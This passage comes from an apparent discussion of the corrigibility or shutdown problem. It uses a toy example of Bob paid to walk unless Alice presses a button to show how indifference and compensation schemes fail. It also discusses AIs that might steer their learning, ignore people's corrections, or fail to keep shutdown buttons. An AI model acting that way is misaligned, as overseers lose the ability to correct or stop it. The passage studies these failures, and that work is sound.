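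Bob has no reason to press the button or to keep Alice from pressing it. He also can't gain by linking a press to a traffic jam, because the device accounts for the jam. The terrified user is therefore an objection to the 2015 formula but not to this one, which resembles Holtman's correction function. The reader said this formula fully solved the narrow problem and wondered why the book still treated it as open.

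The main faults of indifference return in this example:

- **The comparison:** somebody has to estimate a journey that Bob never makes. If the device overestimates the walk to the cathedral by two minutes, a press pays him £2 too much, and he would give up a minute to get Alice to press the button. The reader suggests that an actuary could work out the payment afterwards, but the actuary would have to make the same estimate.
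- **The definition of a press:** if Alice phones Bob instead of using the button, his pay doesn't change, so he keeps walking to the bridge.
- **Upkeep:** if the battery in Bob's receiver is failing, he won't spend a minute replacing it. He will also take a short cut that saves a minute, even if a gate locks behind him and leaves the cathedral 90 minutes away. After a press, the device pays him an extra £71, and he arrives an hour later than he could have.

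The reader noticed that Bob won't give up even a second to prepare for a change of plan, but didn't count it as a fault. It is a fault by the standard in the online material, which calls for an AI that keeps the code for switching its goal and puts the same button on every robot it builds. Much of the disagreement over whether the problem is solved comes from these different definitions. Later forms of compensation come close to solving the problem as the reader defines it, if the estimates are right, but they leave out the harder half of the problem as the online material defines it.

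*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* also expresses regret at presenting the problem as one about shutdown, because its authors had wanted to understand any AI that adjusts its preferences after observing people. Such an AI might steer what it learns, as Armstrong's learning agents do. It might also work out where its preferences would end up and ignore people who say that something has gone wrong. The authors think that accepting correction goes against the way a capable planner works, and that difficulties in a toy model suggest worse ones in reality.

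Other readers objected to this last step. One pointed out that the 2015 paper considers only expected-utility maximisers, and another that a simplified model can make a problem look harder than it is. The second reader said strong confidence would require something like twenty papers, each proving results under different and weaker assumptions. Thornley's theorems begin this work and support both sides, because they show that the difficulty extends well beyond expected-utility maximisers but also identify the assumptions that a designer might drop. The online material concedes that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory, so the failure of a few workshops is limited evidence that nobody can solve it.
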